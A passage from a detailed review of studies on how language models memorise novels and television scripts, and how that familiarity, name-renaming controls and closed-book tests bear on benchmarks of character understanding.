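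Popularity is a somewhat better guide. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 70B on 32 Project Gutenberg books. They gave it 500 tokens at a time and measured how many words its next 30 tokens shared with the original. A book's typical overlap correlated at 0.5 with its number of Goodreads ratings. The highest overlaps, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.95 for *The Communist Manifesto*, 0.91 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 0.76 for *Romeo and Juliet*.

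Some of this correlation may reflect whether the model had seen a book at all. Project Gutenberg added five of the 32 books after Llama's training cutoff, and most of those had few or no ratings. The pattern also had exceptions. The base model reconstructed a good deal of *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, which had only 344 ratings, compared with about 413,000 for *Alice*.

### Why low recall does not mean low familiarity

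A model may fail to recite a novel it has memorized because the prompts are too short. Cooper and colleagues' figure of 12.5% for *Beloved* came from prompts of 50 tokens. With 800 tokens of preceding text, the share that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce rose to nearly 80%.

The additional training that turns a base model into a chatbot can also hide what the model has memorised. Ma and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books and found almost no recall of any of them, including *Alice*, which the base version reproduced almost perfectly. They then trained the chat version on 500 examples of continuing a passage, all taken from other books, and its score on *Alice* rose to about 0.9. The model must therefore have kept the text of *Alice* all along. Researchers usually give character tests to chat models, and a chat model's refusal or failure to recite a book is especially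 weak evidence that it hasn't memorised the text.

A model can also recognise a book whose wording it has never seen. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated passages from their 20 well-known novels into six languages, including Sesotho and Yoruba, in which they could find no published translation of the books. GPT-4o gave the correct title and author for 69% of these passages, but the hidden character's name for only 6%. Much of the recognition came from the names in the passages, as it did in English. Masking them cut average accuracy across all the models from 36.5% to 6.7%.

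### Learning about events nobody had heard of

Testing whether a model can learn a story from documents about it requires a story that is new to the model. *FictionalQA* describes such a test, in which researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, such as which entrepreneur was behind some AI-driven ice cream carts. The researchers kept 3,036 distinct questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents, and gave each four answer options.

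They then continued training several open Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never trained on the questions, but their accuracy still rose, and larger models reached higher scores. Accuracy rose well before the strongest models had memorised the documents word for word, so the models seemed to have learned the facts rather than the wording, which would be gist memory.

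One comparison makes this much less certain. In a version of the experiment that withheld a third of the events entirely, Llama 3.1 8B improved almost as much on events it had never read about:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Withheld events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

Knowledge of particular events would explain only the difference between the two gains, which is half a point and could easily be chance. The rest of the gain must come from something the documents and questions had in common.

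Faulty answer options account for some of the improvement. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions because the researchers used an automated method to choose the wrong answers. The model had picked that phrase before training in about 27% of the questions it learned to answer. It may also have learned what sort of names and phrases GPT-4o tends to invent. The researchers looked for words and names shared between the trained and withheld events that might explain the improvement, and found no clear pattern. They conclude that the models mainly learned general features of the documents.

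*FictionalQA* therefore provides little evidence that the models learned the individual stories. It does show that exposure to similar material can raise a model's score by 13 points on unfamiliar stories, even when neither the test questions nor their source documents were in the training data. The same could happen with novels if a model trained on thousands of study guides learned what answers to literary questions usually look like. Whether to call that contamination depends on what the model has learned. A sense of how jealous people behave in novels is arguably part of understanding characters, but the ability to reject a silly answer option is not.

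Without the withheld events, the whole rise would have looked like memory of the invented stories. A comparison between famous and obscure novels needs a similar control, with questions written the same way for both.

### Facts from retellings and traits from dialogue

*Hubble* offers clearer evidence that a model can learn specific facts from retellings. Wei and colleagues created biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and occupation. In one set of runs, the models trained only on different rewordings of each biography, yet they could supply missing details. When a question gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on many different rewordings than on the same number of identical copies. Repeating the same text apparently made recall depend more on the exact wording.

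Reviews and recaps could plausibly teach a model a novel's plot in the same way. However, Wei and colleagues did not find this benefit for all reworded text. Training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, did not enable the models to answer the originals.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing character understanding. They inserted dialogues whose speakers talked in keeping with assigned personas, which are short descriptions of what a person is like. The training text included each speaker's username but not the persona. The models memorised the dialogues, but when given a username and ten possible personas, they chose little better than at random. They did better at choosing a username to match a persona. On dialogues it had seen 64 times, the larger model was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten usernames.

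These models learned the speakers' words without learning much about the speakers. They were far smaller than the models people usually test on fiction, and a larger one might infer more from the same dialogue. The biographies, by contrast, stated their facts outright, as a study guide does when it calls a character generous. A model may therefore learn more about what a character is like from talk about a novel than from the novel itself, although neither *Hubble* nor *FictionalQA* tested this on real fiction.

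## Television, film and novel tests with the characters renamed

Jiang and Ferraro worked with real series, films and novels, rather than invented people and events like those in *Hubble* and *FictionalQA*. They took six existing tests of character understanding, replaced the main characters' names and measured how three models' scores changed. Every score fell, one by 46 percentage points. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drops to the models' reliance on memory, mostly verbatim memory. This is probably partly right, but the new names also made some questions harder for reasons unrelated to memory, and this seems to have affected the largest drop most.

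Jiang and Ferraro's study has two versions. *Memorization Over Reasoning?* (December 2024) reported results for GPT-4o alone. *Beyond Math*, which they presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, added Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. All three models date from 2024.

### Six tests on one scene

In a scene from the crime series *CSI*, a suspect called Peter Berglund tells the investigator Grissom that he will still have to convince a jury. Grissom takes off his gloves and asks whether Peter has ever been to the theatre, because there is a play called *Six Degrees of Separation*. Jiang and Ferraro use this scene to illustrate what each of the six tests asks for, although most of the tests draw on other works:

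| Task | What the model would do with the scene | Benchmark and its material |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker guessing | Match the labels P0 and P1 to Peter and Grissom | *TVShowGuess*: five television series |
| Criminal-role detection | Mark every mention of the criminal, Peter | CSI corpus: 39 episodes |
| Coreference | Work out that "his" refers to Grissom | MovieCoref: nine film scripts |
| Question answering | Find the name of the play Grissom mentions | FriendsQA: 1,222 scenes of *Friends* |
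| Personality | Choose the trait that fits Grissom, such as "analytical" | PERSONET: about 32,000 extracts from 33 classic books |
| Summarising | Summarise the scene | SummScreen: 91 television series |

For speaker guessing, question answering and personality, the score is the percentage of correct answers. Criminal-role detection and coreference use F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the right items and flags few wrong ones. Summarising uses ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. A five-point fall therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every task.

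### Recognising a work with and without its names

Before changing these tests, Jiang and Ferraro checked whether the models knew the works. They collected 200 passages, averaging 312 words, with five from each of 11 television series, nine films and 20 novels, and asked the models to identify the source of each passage. In one example, Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard argue about whether to take a test that rates couples, and the right answer is *The Big Bang Theory*.

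They repeated this source identification with the names changed in three ways. Masking replaces a name with a neutral label, same-culture renaming uses another English name, and cross-culture renaming uses a Chinese one. The table shows a line from *Friends* under each method, along with the percentage of sources each model identified:

| Names | Example | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
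| Original | "Phoebe, honey, if you hate it so much…" | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Masked | "Speaker A, honey…" | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Same-culture | "Susan, honey…" | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Cross-culture | "Xiaomei, honey…" | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Cross-culture renaming lowered recognition more than any other method for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but for Llama, masking lowered it by two points more than cross-culture renaming did. Jiang and Ferraro chose cross-culture renaming for the six benchmarks.

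High scores with the original names have been interpreted as evidence of verbatim memory, but a model that knows only the cast list can connect Sheldon, Leonard and Penny with *The Big Bang Theory*. In the 2024 version, Jiang and Ferraro found that GPT-4o identified 96% of sources from 25 words when the names were present and 26% when they were not. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar fall when they masked the names in passages from novels. Source identification therefore shows familiarity with a work, but most of that familiarity may consist of knowing who is in it.

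GPT-4o still identified 40% of sources when the characters had Chinese names. It may have recognised the plot, the setting, particular phrases or names that were left unchanged. In the six benchmarks, Jiang and Ferraro changed only the main characters' names, and if they did the same here, many minor characters would have kept theirs. The scene about the couples' test also mentions someone called Koothrappali, a surname found in few other works.

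*ANIMASK* describes showing six models the opening 300 words of each candidate story and asking them to identify the work. This probe is useful for choosing unfamiliar stories because it is so easy to pass that a model that fails, even with the names in place, probably knows little about the story. Passing is less informative, since the model may know the whole plot or just the cast.

### Scores before and after renaming

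These are the results for the six benchmarks, averaged over three runs, with the original score first and the score after renaming second:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guessing | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Criminal-role detection | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarising | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Coreference | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
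| FriendsQA | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Personality | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

GPT-4o lost 46.2 points on speaker guessing, 17.2 on criminal-role detection, 5.7 on FriendsQA and 4.0 on personality. (The abstract of the 2026 version gives the largest fall as 45.2 points and its introduction gives 45.8, but the scores in the table differ by 46.2.)

The abstract of the 2024 version reported much smaller falls, from 96% to 72% in source identification and by up to 18% on the character tasks. The 18% is evidently the fall in criminal-role detection from 50.1 to 32.9, which was the largest at the time and is unchanged in the 2026 version. The new headline figure comes from speaker guessing, where Jiang and Ferraro had first reported a fall from 44.8 to 30.2. That fall tripled because GPT-4o's score with the original names rose by 33 points, perhaps with a different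 prompt or selection of scenes, and not because renaming did more harm. Its score with the new names hardly changed between the versions.

The results on FriendsQA changed in a similar way. Renaming the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.7 points in 2024 and 5.7 in 2026, by which time its score with the original names had risen from 29.3 to 44.3. The size of these effects depends a good deal on details of the set-up. The personality results may also rest on few questions. Every published PERSONET score is an even whole number, as it would be with 50 questions. If there were 50, GPT-4o's four-point fall amounts to two questions.

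Jiang and Ferraro attribute the differences between tasks to what the model has to predict. Speaker guessing and criminal-role detection are "action-oriented", and a model can do them by linking a cue directly to a label. Personality questions are "motivation-oriented" and encourage the model to infer a character's state of mind. Jiang and Ferraro also classify FriendsQA as motivation-oriented, which is odd because finding the name of a play doesn't involve anyone's motives.

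The location of the answer seems to be a more useful explanation. In FriendsQA, the answer is a phrase in the dialogue. In PERSONET, the extract shows how a character behaves and the options list the possible traits. Renaming the characters leaves this information in place. In speaker guessing, the answer is a person's identity, and the evidence for it may be in another episode. This explanation doesn't account for Llama's 16-point fall on personality, though with 50 questions some of that could be chance.

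### Guessing who someone is without knowing them

Sang and colleagues designed speaker guessing to require knowledge of the characters. In one of their scenes from *Friends*, Rachel is unsure whether she can have caffeine, and another character tells her that a single cup of coffee won't affect her milk, because he went through this with Ben and Carol. A regular viewer can tell that the speaker is Ross, because Ben is his son and Carol his former wife. No earlier scene shows the couple discussing coffee, so the viewer is reasoning from what they know about Ross, which is the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

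Jiang and Ferraro's list of Chinese names for the characters in *Friends* changes Ross to Meilin. A model could understand a scene, recognise the episode and conclude that the speaker must be Ben's father, yet still be unable to match him to one of the new names. Its score would fall even if it had never memorised any of the script.

Jiang and Ferraro partly anticipated this problem. They had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the characters and supplied them with the renamed scenes, so the model could match speakers to descriptions. But the description of Ross calls him insecure, somewhat neurotic and vulnerable, and does not mention a son or a former wife. The descriptions did not reliably help. In the 2024 version, they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with Chinese names from 35.5% to 28.2% but raised it with neutral labels from 16.7% to 26.4%.

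Cases like the coffee scene are common. Sang and colleagues found that a reader needs earlier events to identify 46% of the speakers in *Friends* and 68% in *The Big Bang Theory*. The two series average 57%, slightly below the "more than 60%" in their introduction. The benchmark supplies the previous scenes, but Jiang and Ferraro describe giving GPT-4o only an excerpt, so it had to rely on whatever it had learned about the characters in pretraining. The best model that Sang and colleagues built in 2022 scored 75.0%, but they had trained it on scenes from the same five series with the speakers labelled.

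A model could score high with the original names because it remembers the gist of the series, even if it has no memory of the dialogue being tested. One of Sang and colleagues' annotators had not watched the seasons in the test, yet identified 98.7% of the speakers in *Friends* and 89.8% in *The Big Bang Theory*.

### Below the level of chance

The renamed scores are also too low. Sang and colleagues report that choosing at random among the main characters in a scene gives 36.6% accuracy on their test set. After renaming, the three models scored between 29.7% and 32.0%. If Jiang and Ferraro used a similar mix of scenes and kept the original format, as they say they did, all three models did worse than random guessing.

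Loss of familiarity alone shouldn't push the score below chance, because a reader can identify many speakers without knowing the series. In the coffee scene, Rachel thanks Joey by name after he hands her a cup. That clue still works if Joey is renamed Cuixia in both the dialogue and the answer options. By Sang and colleagues' count, 54% of the speakers in *Friends* and 32% in *The Big Bang Theory* can be identified without knowledge of earlier events. A reader who got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 68% on *Friends* and 58% on *The Big Bang Theory*. GPT-4o would make some mistakes, but it should still identify a fair share of these speakers. A score below chance therefore suggests that the new names misled it.

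The 2024 version contains a likely explanation. Jiang and Ferraro tried a wider range of replacements there, with these results for GPT-4o on speaker guessing, without character descriptions:

| Names in the scene | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% |
| Chinese, same gender | 35.5% |
| English, same gender | 34.2% |
| Chinese, opposite gender | 20.2% |
| Neutral labels | 16.7% |
| English, opposite gender | 15.5% |
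| Taken from other series | 12.3% |
| Original, with genders swapped | 7.3% |

GPT-4o scored at about the level of chance when the characters were given new names of the right gender. Its score fell another 15 to 19 points when the new names were of the wrong gender, presumably because it inferred from the dialogue whether a man or a woman was speaking and looked for a name to match, which is a sensible way to read. Names from other series lowered its score even further, to 12.3%, probably because GPT-4o associated them with different people.

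Jiang and Ferraro (2026) say their cross-culture names keep each character's gender, but the names they list for *Friends* turn Monica into Bojing, Joey into Cuixia and Ross into Meilin, and they label this list as gender-swapped in their appendix. If they used it for the main experiment, some of the 46-point fall comes from giving characters names of the other gender.

The same appendix compares GPT-4's descriptions of the characters in a *Friends* scene before and after they were renamed. GPT-4 called Phoebe "quirky" and "eccentric" under her own name and "offbeat and unusual" as Yunsheng. It described Ross as vulnerable and in turmoil both times. But after the renaming, it referred to Monica as "he" and Joey as "she". This is only one scene, but GPT-4 seems to have inferred the personalities from the dialogue and the genders from the names.

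In the 2024 figures for speaker guessing, Chinese and English names of the right gender produced almost the same accuracy. This gives little support to the objection that Chinese names may confuse a model because they are out of place in an American sitcom. But both scores are so close to chance that any extra harm from the Chinese names would be hard to see.

### What renaming did to the other tasks

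Gender is also one of the main clues in coreference. A reader easily connects "she" to a woman called Catherine, but the same sentence is confusing if Catherine has been given a man's name. In 2024, Jiang and Ferraro reported swapping genders across cultures in all six benchmarks, and GPT-4o's coreference scores were the same then as in 2026. Its 8.7-point fall may therefore have little to do with knowing the films.

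The renaming in the personality test gave some characters more than one new name. The list for *The Count of Monte Cristo* has separate names for Dantès (Danqing), the Count (Nüxia) and Monte Cristo (Mingxia), who are all the same man. In the original, a reader can easily tell that "the Count" and "Monte Cristo" are one person, but nothing connects Nüxia with Mingxia. The priest Faria also has two new names. GPT-4o and DeepSeek lost only four points on this test despite this, which suggests that a reader can often judge a trait from the extract without being sure whose trait it is.

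Criminal-role detection is the hardest result to interpret. Jiang and Ferraro list Grissom, Catherine, Nick, Sara and Brass as the *CSI* names they replaced, and all five are regular members of the investigating team. The culprit is usually a character who appears in only one episode, such as Peter Berglund. If the list is complete, most of the culprits kept their names, and a model that had learned from a recap that Peter was the culprit could still have used that knowledge.

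GPT-4o nevertheless lost 17 points. It may have failed to recognise the episode without the team's names. It may also have lost a simpler advantage, since anyone who knows that Grissom and Catherine are investigators can rule them out as suspects at once, but the names Jingbo and Jingwen offer no such clue. Knowing who the regulars are is a form of familiarity and inflates the score, but a new viewer would learn this within minutes, and it is far less than having memorised the script.

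Renaming characters can lower a model's summarisation score even when its summary is accurate. ROUGE scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary, and character names are among the most common words in an episode summary. Unless the names in the reference change too, a model loses points each time it writes "Bojing" where the reference has "Monica".

### Three people take the test

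To answer the objection that renaming removes information a reader needs, Jiang and Ferraro checked whether it also lowers people's scores. They gave three adults the same 100 four-option questions about short excerpts from television scripts, first with the original names and then with the new ones. Of the two who had never seen the series, one went from 46.2% to 47.1% and the other from 60.7% to 58.0%. The third, who knew the series, went from 86.6% to 84.4%. None of them marked any question as unsolvable after the change.

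They report the largest change as 2.2 points, although the second participant's score fell by 2.7. The appendix also lists a fall of 7.2 points for the third participant, apparently a misprint for 2.2. None of these differences is large, and three participants are too few to conclude much from them.

The order of the two rounds is a more serious weakness. The human participants all answered the questions with the original names first, so when they saw the same scenes again they could remember their answers or work out that Bojing was Monica, while the models had no such help. A fairer test would give the renamed version to people who hadn't seen the original version. The questions were also multiple choice, with four options each, so the result may not carry over to summarising, coreference or finding every mention of a criminal.

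In a second check, the participants saw each renamed excerpt with its official answer and judged whether the renaming had changed that answer or made it ambiguous. They found no problem in any of 300 judgements. This is decent evidence that the official answers remained valid, but it does not show that a reader could still find them, because the participants had already been shown the answers.

The study's one participant who knew the series scored 26 to 40 points higher than the other two with the original names, and 26 to 37 points higher with the new ones. Familiarity therefore appears to raise human scores on these questions as well, by an amount comparable to the models' larger losses. With only three participants, though, the fan may just have been better at such tests. If the gap is real, renaming did not remove the fan's advantage, presumably because the fan still recognised the characters.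 A model that recognised them equally well would also keep its advantage, and its score would not reveal that familiarity had helped.

### Asking a model not to remember

Jiang and Ferraro also tried to control the model's use of memory through the prompt, keeping the original names. They wrote two prompts for speaker guessing. In the verbatim prompt, they told the model to retrieve the names directly from memory of the dialogue, without inferring anything from traits or context. In the gist prompt, they told it to analyse relationships, key events and personality traits and to "match them with known characters", without retrieving who said the lines.

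The verbatim prompt made little difference, but the gist prompt lowered scores. GPT-4o scored 78.2% with no special instruction, between 77% and 78% with two wordings of the verbatim prompt, and about 70% with two wordings of the gist prompt. Llama fell from 60% to about 52% under the gist prompt, and DeepSeek from 56% to just under 50%. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models rely on verbatim memory by default, because telling them to use it barely changes their scores, and that the gist prompt makes them rely on it less.

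The scores don't establish this. A model may be unable to follow an instruction about how to reach its answer, and its score would also stay the same if it ignored the verbatim prompt. The gist prompt still depends on familiarity, since a model must know a character to match a speaker to them. At most, the comparison separates two ways of using what a model has learned about *Friends*.

The paper's summary of these results is also more favourable than its figures. The abstract states that gist prompting "maintains performance", but the paper gives results with the original names only for speaker guessing, where accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.6 points, which the paper calls approximately 10%. For the renamed benchmarks, the paper reports that performance "partially recovers" with gist prompting. But adding the gist prompt to the renamed text lowered the score in 15 of the 18 combinations of task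 and model, mostly by less than five points, and left one unchanged. It raised GPT-4o's personality score by 2.0 points and Llama's FriendsQA score by 1.4, and both remained below their original levels.

The new names had already made memory harder to use, so any reasoning ability that the models normally neglected in favour of memory should have appeared here, but these prompts revealed very little. Jiang and Ferraro also suggest that too much memory can harm a model's reasoning, based on the same two small rises in scores under the constraints.

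### More careful renaming with newer models

*STAGE* (2026) describes a later benchmark that avoids many of these problems. It covers 151 complete film screenplays in English and Chinese, averaging about 30,000 words, and the models tested include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also made a renamed version of every screenplay. They replaced English names with other English names and Chinese names with other Chinese names, renamed selected fictional places, organisations and objects, and removed the film titles. They treated a character's nicknames and aliases as belonging to one person, and made the same changes in the questions and reference answers. In *August: Osage County*, for example, Barbara becomes Clara Ford and her mother Violet Weston becomes Vivian Weston.

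The 5,010 questions require evidence from several scenes. One asks how Clara goes from trying to steady her family in a crisis to taking over the house and finally breaking with Vivian. The models write their own answers, so they can't score by picking an option at random. Renaming the characters had only small and uncertain effects on accuracy. It also produced no reliable change in a separate task, where models kept a running record of each character's goals, knowledge and relationships.

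Withholding the screenplay, by contrast, lowered accuracy on the questions by 41.7 to 51.6 points. GPT-5.5 had the highest average accuracy with passages from the screenplay, at 62.5%, so without them the models answered at most about a fifth of the questions correctly. They evidently needed to read the text to answer most of the questions. However, their accuracy without the screenplay may be somewhat too low, because the prompt told them to answer "from the question alone", which could have discouraged them from using what they remembered about the film.

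*STAGE* and the study by Jiang and Ferraro differ in their models, names, works and questions, so it isn't possible to say which difference explains the contrast. The questions probably matter a great deal. A model can find Clara's gradual break with her mother in the screenplay, whereas a short excerpt may contain nothing to show that a speaker is Ross. The gentler renaming may also matter, because well-matched names are less likely to mislead a model about who is who.

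The models in *STAGE* may have known the films even though renaming the characters had little effect on their scores. The researchers acknowledge that a distinctive plot can still identify a film, and in their own example Vivian keeps the surname Weston. A model that recognised *August: Osage County* from its quarrels over a funeral and a mother's pills could use what it knew about the film in both versions. That would raise both scores equally, so comparing them would not reveal the model's familiarity with the film.

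## Describing characters and answering questions without the novel

A closed-book test, which asks a model about a story without supplying the text, can show at least in part how much the model already knows, because any correct answer must come from familiarity or a lucky guess. Renaming the characters can't show this if the model still recognises the story. Researchers have run closed-book tests on whole novels and found accuracies from 4% to 44%, though much of that range comes from how they chose the questions and marked the answers.

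### Describing a character with and without the book

*BOOKWORM* (Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller, 2024) gives models two writing tasks about characters in Project Gutenberg books. A description is a profile averaging 89 words. An analysis runs to about 600 words and covers the character's motives, development and social setting. For Esther Summerson, one of the narrators of *Bleak House*, the human-written description calls her selfless and nurturing. The analysis adds that she may mother everyone because she never had a caring mother herself.

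Most of the runs used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024 with a limit of 8,192 tokens of text. The researchers tested it with the opening of the book, the paragraphs that mention the character, the whole book in pieces, a summary of the book, and no text. For the whole book, the model wrote drafts from the pieces and then merged them. In a separate run, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the first 128,000 tokens of each book, which is most or all of a typical novel in the set.

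The table compares the results with the human-written versions. "Wording" is the ROUGE score, "names" is the percentage of names in the human version that the model also mentioned, and "facts" is how far GPT-4o-mini judged the two texts to agree on facts. Each cell gives the score for descriptions first, then the score for analyses.

| Model and text supplied | Wording | Names | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
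| Llama, nothing | 18.3 / 17.0 | 31.4 / 28.8 | 51.3 / 52.3 |
| Llama, opening of the book | 17.2 / 16.3 | 28.2 / 20.7 | – |
| Llama, paragraphs about the character | 18.6 / 16.6 | 32.3 / 22.8 | 52.6 / 52.0 |
| Llama, whole book in pieces | 17.7 / 15.7 | 29.4 / 23.2 | – |
| Llama, summary | 18.8 / 17.0 | 26.6 / 29.1 | 63.2 / 55.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, first 128,000 tokens | 18.2 / 16.2 | 37.0 / 31.0 | – |

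Giving Llama text about the character raised its scores for descriptions by about one point or less and slightly lowered its scores for analyses. Llama also scored higher with no text than it did after processing the whole book in pieces.

Papoudakis and colleagues conclude from the analyses that the model's pretraining data included the human-written texts. That is plausible, but the model could also have learned much the same things from other essays about the novels. The extracts may also have harmed Llama's analyses, which mentioned fewer of the right names when it had them, perhaps because it relied too much on the extracted scenes and too little on the rest of the book.

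The wording scores for descriptions also fall in a narrow range, which makes it hard for a good description to stand out. Sentences picked at random from those that mention the character score 11.6, and sentences picked by consulting the human-written description score 21.5.

However, the test may understate what Llama knew. The published prompt includes the character's name but not the book's title. If the researchers used it unchanged, the model had to guess which Mary or Gloucester they meant.

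GPT-4o-mini's output included more of the right names than Llama's, but the researchers never ran it without the text. Its advantage could come from processing more of the book or from greater prior familiarity with it.

### Why the source of the model answer matters

Papoudakis and colleagues scraped the human-written texts from five study-guide sites: SparkNotes, LitCharts, GradeSaver, CliffsNotes and Shmoop. A model that has learned these guides can therefore score well without knowing anything else about the novel.

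Some of the information in the guides isn't in the novels. The SparkNotes analysis of Lewis Carroll's Alice mentions a critic who called her a "disembodied intellect". The description of Tita Bordereaux, from Henry James's *The Aspern Papers*, mentions that James renamed her Tina when he revised the book in 1908.

The researchers also used a program to check whether any single paragraph of the book supported each sentence of the human-written texts. It found no such paragraph for about 35% of the sentences in descriptions and 39% in analyses. Some of these sentences will have support that the program missed, and others will be fair conclusions from several chapters. But a model that has learned the guide already has those conclusions, while one that has learned only the novel has to infer them and may reasonably infer different ones.

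The summaries came from the same websites. Giving Llama a summary raised its descriptions' agreement on facts by 12 points, compared with 1 point when it was given the paragraphs from the novel. A summary would help anyway because it condenses the whole plot, but Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the shared source gave it an unfair advantage.

### Removing the questions that models already know

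Questions with short, definite answers avoid some of these problems. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *SagaScale*, a set of such questions about 77 novels in English and 26 in Chinese. They had DeepSeek R1 write 11,584 questions from plot summaries on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike, and matching passages from the novels. One question is what event allows Toad to escape after he confesses to the engine driver, and the answer is that the train goes through a tunnel.

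They then asked four models every question without supplying the book, and deleted any question that at least one model answered correctly. Together with checks for accuracy and for whether real readers would ask such a thing, this left 1,124 questions. Du and colleagues then ran a closed-book test on the survivors, with GPT-4o judging the answers. It agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 100. The table gives the percentage correct:

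| Model | Standard mode | Reasoning mode | Used to filter the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 11.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 10.4 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0 | 10.0 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | – | |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 7.3 | yes |
| o4-mini | – | 6.9 | |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5 | 5.5 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.2 | 6.4 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8 | 5.2 | |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | – | |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | – | yes |
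| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | – | |

These scores are low because the researchers had already removed every question that at least one of four models could answer from memory. This closed-book filter removed more than half of the original 11,584 questions, which is more telling than the scores. The best of the four models must have answered at least an eighth of the original questions on its own, and probably many more.

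Du and colleagues don't report closed-book scores by language, but they give the number of questions in each language before and after filtering. About 13% of the Chinese questions and 8% of the English ones remained. The models may have been more familiar with the English novels, though the other checks could have contributed to the difference.

The counts for individual novels hint that a book's fame affected how many of its questions remained. Only two remained for *Pride and Prejudice*, two for *Emma* and one for *Jane Eyre*, compared with 21 for *The Mysteries of Udolpho* and 20 for Wilkie Collins's *The Law and the Lady*. But 55 remained for *The Three-Body Problem*, which is well known, and only one for the little-read *Across the Zodiac*. The number of questions written for each book must have varied too, so the counts are only weak evidence.

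The four filtering models scored between 4% and 10% on the surviving questions, even though each had already failed all of them with the same prompt. If a model either knows an answer or doesn't, these four should have scored zero the second time. Inconsistent judging may explain some of this, as may a change of mode for Claude Opus 4. Even so, one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has no memory of a scene.

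### The 44.1% for *Dream of the Red Chamber*

*NS-ST-GraphRAG* (Lin, 2026) reports a much higher figure, a closed-book accuracy of 44.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 on 104 questions about *Dream of the Red Chamber*. This eighteenth-century Chinese novel has 120 chapters and some 400 named characters. Each question required a two-part answer in the model's own words. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared each part with the relevant chapters, and Lin counted an answer as correct only if both parts were right.

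That percentage covers only 59 of the 104 answers, because the judge gave no verdict on the other 45. It approved 26 of the 59. Lin attributes such failures to the judge using up its output allowance on reasoning before reaching a decision. The judge also gave no verdict on 35 of the official answers, so a missing verdict doesn't mean that an answer was wrong. Accuracy across all 104 answers would be 25% if the 45 were all wrong and 68% if they were all right.

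Lin also scored the closed-book answers by text matching, a stricter method that accepted 12.5% of them. This method is too strict because it rejects correct paraphrases. When the same model was given the relevant chapters, text matching accepted only 23.1% of its answers, while the judge accepted 91.5% of those it ruled on.

A second set of 120 questions, from chapters not used in the first set, gave a firmer result. The judge ruled on 113 closed-book answers and approved 27.4%. The model correctly answered 41% of general questions, but only 23% of those tied to a particular place and 19% of those tied to a particular time in the story. General questions made up 78% of the first set and 35% of the second. Applying the second set's success rates to the first set's mix of question types gives about 36%, so the change in mix could account for roughly half the gap between 27.4% and the first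 set's 44.1%.

DeepSeek V3.2 seems to have remembered a fair amount of the novel's gist but not much of its exact wording, at least under this prompt. Lin asked the model to support its answers with evidence from the novel. In the first set, none of the 104 closed-book answers included a fully accurate quotation, though 12 contained some matching fragments.

The tests by Lin and by Du and colleagues had no answer options, so the correction for guessing doesn't apply, and the closed-book score is a rough estimate of k, the share of items the model already knows. On Lin's second set, a simple system that retrieved passages from the novel scored 85.0%. With a k of 27.4%, the earlier formula implies that it would have scored about 79% without familiarity, so familiarity inflated its score by 6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% on the filtered questions when it had the whole novel, and its k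 of 10.4% implies an inflation of only 2 points. Both estimates assume that the known questions were no easier than the rest.

### Changing the novel instead of withholding it

Another option is to supply the novel in an altered form. *XL2Bench* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of very long documents, does this with Chinese and English fiction. Its tasks include describing a character, analysing the relationship between two characters and replying in a character's voice. On the unaltered Chinese novels, GPT-4 Turbo's ROUGE scores were 23.1 for character description and 49.1 for relationship analysis.

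Ni and colleagues used language models to translate Chinese novels into English and English ones into Chinese, and to replace key information such as names, places and times. They also inserted text into the novels. They report that scores declined and take this as evidence that the alterations reduce contamination.

But scores could have declined for other reasons. A machine translation may introduce mistakes. It also leaves the plot intact, so a model may still recognise the novel, as GPT-4o often did in Srivastava and colleagues' tests. Replacing names can confuse a model about who is who, as it probably did in Jiang and Ferraro's tests. Inserting text lengthens the document, and Ni and colleagues found that performance drops markedly with length.

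The Chinese novels averaged more than 570,000 characters in length, so a typical one was far too long to fit within GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token limit in a single pass. Some of the model's score on the original versions may therefore have come from memory of chapters that weren't in the prompt.

Making the same changes to a novel that no model had encountered would help separate these explanations. If scores on that novel fell by as much, the loss would have little to do with familiarity.

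### Counting the dead in *Dracula*

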